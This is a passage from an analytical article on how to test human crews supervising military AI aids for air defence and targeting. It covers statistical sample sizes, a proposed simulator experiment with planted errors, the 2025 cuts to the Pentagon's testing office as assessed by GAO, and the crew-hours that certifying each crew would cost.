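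Independence is hard to arrange with people as well. Thirty operators could each judge 100 proposals at two minutes apiece, which would take 100 hours of work in total. But a careless operator tends to be careless repeatedly, so her 100 decisions carry less information than single decisions by 100 different people. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. With *m* = 100 and a modest ρ of 0.05, the 3,000 trials are worth about 500. A clean run would then support an upper bound of about 1 in 170.

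Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because it would mean about 14 wrong targets over the more than 13,600 strikes that Centcom counted in the Iran war. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without an error, more than any crew could complete before the next software update.

Testers can reduce the burden by measuring separately how many proposals are wrong and how many of the wrong ones the crew misses. If tests on recorded data show that fewer than 1 per cent of proposals are wrong, the crew has to miss fewer than 10 per cent of the wrong ones to keep missed errors below 1 in 1,000 proposals. Catching all of 30 planted errors would support the 10 per cent figure. This saves mostly crew time, because software can work through thousands of recordings overnight. If each bound has 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed confidence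 in the combined bound falls to 90 per cent.

Planting errors in recorded data can reduce the amount of testing needed, but testers have to justify three assumptions. The planted errors must be as hard to notice as real ones, crews must search as carefully when errors are rare as when they appear several times an hour, and the recorded data must resemble what crews will see in the next war. The Department of Defense guidebook reports CDAO's view that current methods are insufficient for AI because they wrongly assume that a few test points can predict its performance.

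A successful test therefore cannot justify removing other safeguards against the gravest errors. If an airliner could be in range, the crew still needs a link to air traffic control, and the unit a way to stop an engagement. Reports of near misses are also valuable, because there will be many more near misses than disasters.

### A test with trained crews

An adequate test of an air-defence aid might use 24 qualified crews, each with at least a month's experience of the aid. Each crew would complete six two-hour simulator sessions, covering two workloads and three versions of the console: the present display, a redesigned one, and the same radar picture with no aid. Without the last version, testers could not tell whether crews perform better with the aid than without it.

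Each session would contain 240 tracks drawn from recordings that the developers had never seen. Crews would only monitor and identify tracks in the quiet sessions, but in the busy ones they would also answer the radio, write reports and deal with a failed sensor. The number of tracks and errors would stay the same, so a difference in results would reflect the extra work. Crews would take the sessions in different orders and never see the same track twice.

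The aid would be wrong on 12 tracks in each session, or 5 per cent. It would label four civil aircraft and two friendly military aircraft as hostile, and would give no alert for six hostile aircraft. It would correctly label another 12 hostile aircraft. Eighteen hostile aircraft are far more than most crews ever see, but a realistic mix would produce too few decisions to count.

| Outcome | Chances to observe it, per display and workload |
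|---|---|
| Civil aircraft labelled hostile, and the crew approves an attack | 96 |
| Friendly military aircraft labelled hostile, and the crew approves an attack | 48 |
| Hostile aircraft without an alert, and the crew finds it in time | 144 |
| Correct "hostile" label, and the crew rejects it | 288 |

Testers would also record how long each decision took and which sources the crew opened. A crew that rejected every "hostile" label would catch all the wrong ones, so the last row matters as much as the others. Scorers would not know which display a crew had used.

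The test could detect a difference of about 9 percentage points between two displays in the share of wrong labels caught at one workload, assuming that crews catch about 80 per cent and that the trials are independent. With both workloads combined, it could detect a difference of about 6 or 7 points. The real margins would be wider because one crew's decisions resemble each other. If none of the 96 wrongly labelled civil aircraft led to an approved attack, the upper bound on the rate of approved attacks after a wrong label would be about 3 per cent. If recorded data also showed that the aid labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civil aircraft hostile, the combined risk of a civil aircraft being labelled hostile and then approved for attack would be below about 1 in 32,000, under the assumptions already given.

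Commanders would need to set pass marks before the first session. One reasonable condition is that crews using the aid approve attacks on no more civil aircraft than crews without it, in both busy and quiet sessions. After a few weeks of normal use, a smaller group could repeat the test with only one or two planted errors per session, to see whether attention had dropped. A test for a targeting platform could follow the same plan with buildings instead of tracks. Some database entries would be out of date, and the correct answer would sometimes be in a source outside the platform.

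The experiment takes 288 crew-hours, plus the work of preparing recordings and running the simulator. That is a substantial demand on busy units but small compared with the cost of an air-defence programme. The experiment also needs independent staff with the authority to insist on a difficult test.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cut by citing an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not help the department deploy the best systems quickly. The memo put the savings at more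 than $300 million a year. It also ended contractor support, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

Estimates of the size of the cut depend on whether they count staff or authorised posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, and a defence official described a cut of more than half. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The congressional letter takes its figure from this report. Some of the 126 posts were presumably vacant.

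The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, but by GAO's count of posts, the load rose from about two programmes per civilian to nearly six. These averages include administrative staff, so the officers who assess programmes each have more than the average. Some told GAO that they now cover kinds of warfare outside their expertise. They also lost access to the contractor-managed central store of test data for about two months.

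GAO concluded that the changes reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. According to the Office of Senator Warren, GAO also found a greater risk that weapons with undocumented shortfalls will reach troops. The letter's signatories want the cuts reversed, but the staffing figures and this warning come from GAO. GAO attributes the shorter oversight list to several factors, so the 92 missing programmes cannot be attributed to the staff cuts alone.

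As of May 2026 the department had not given Congress an analysis to support the reorganisation, according to the letter. The department can fairly argue that DOT&E mostly supervises tests that the services run, and that duplicate supervision wastes time and money. A smaller office might do well if it concentrated on the riskiest systems. The oversight list also covers few rapid projects, where fast-changing software is likely to appear. In February 2026 it included only 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route for quick prototyping and fielding. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of such programmes, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data.

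None of these figures shows how many AI systems lost oversight. The December 2024 manual calls for more complicated tests, with operators and after updates, but the office responsible for checking those tests now has about a quarter of its former civilian posts.

### What certifying crews would cost

Certifying each crew together with its software version, as in the 2026 "humans as handlers" proposal, would address two of the suspected gaps, the lack of joint testing and the lack of retesting after updates. The main drawback would be the crew time required.

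Suppose each crew is tested on 30 planted wrong labels, so that catching all of them would support a miss rate below 10 per cent. If 5 per cent of tracks carry a wrong label, the crew has to work through 600 tracks, which takes five hours at two a minute. For a force the size of the one in Iraq in 2003, with 54 Patriot batteries and an assumed four crews each, one round of certification would take 1,080 crew-hours. If crews were recertified after every update, updates every six months would require ten hours a year from each crew. Monthly updates would raise this to 60 hours, or almost 13,000 crew-hours a year across the force, and the force would also need simulators and examiners.

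A crew that normally catches 95 per cent of errors has only about a one in five chance of catching 30 in a row, so a unit that required a perfect score on a 30-error test would fail most of its good crews. A lower pass mark would support a weaker claim about each crew that passed. Frequent changes of personnel would mean more testing if crews had to requalify whenever a new operator joined.

Armed forces could save time by testing each version thoroughly with a sample of crews, then having every other crew practise only on cases where the update had changed the software's answer. Forty such cases at half a minute each would take 20 minutes. This approach would not certify individual crews, so a weak one could go unnoticed. Updating less often would also save time, but crews would keep using software with faults that the developers had already corrected.
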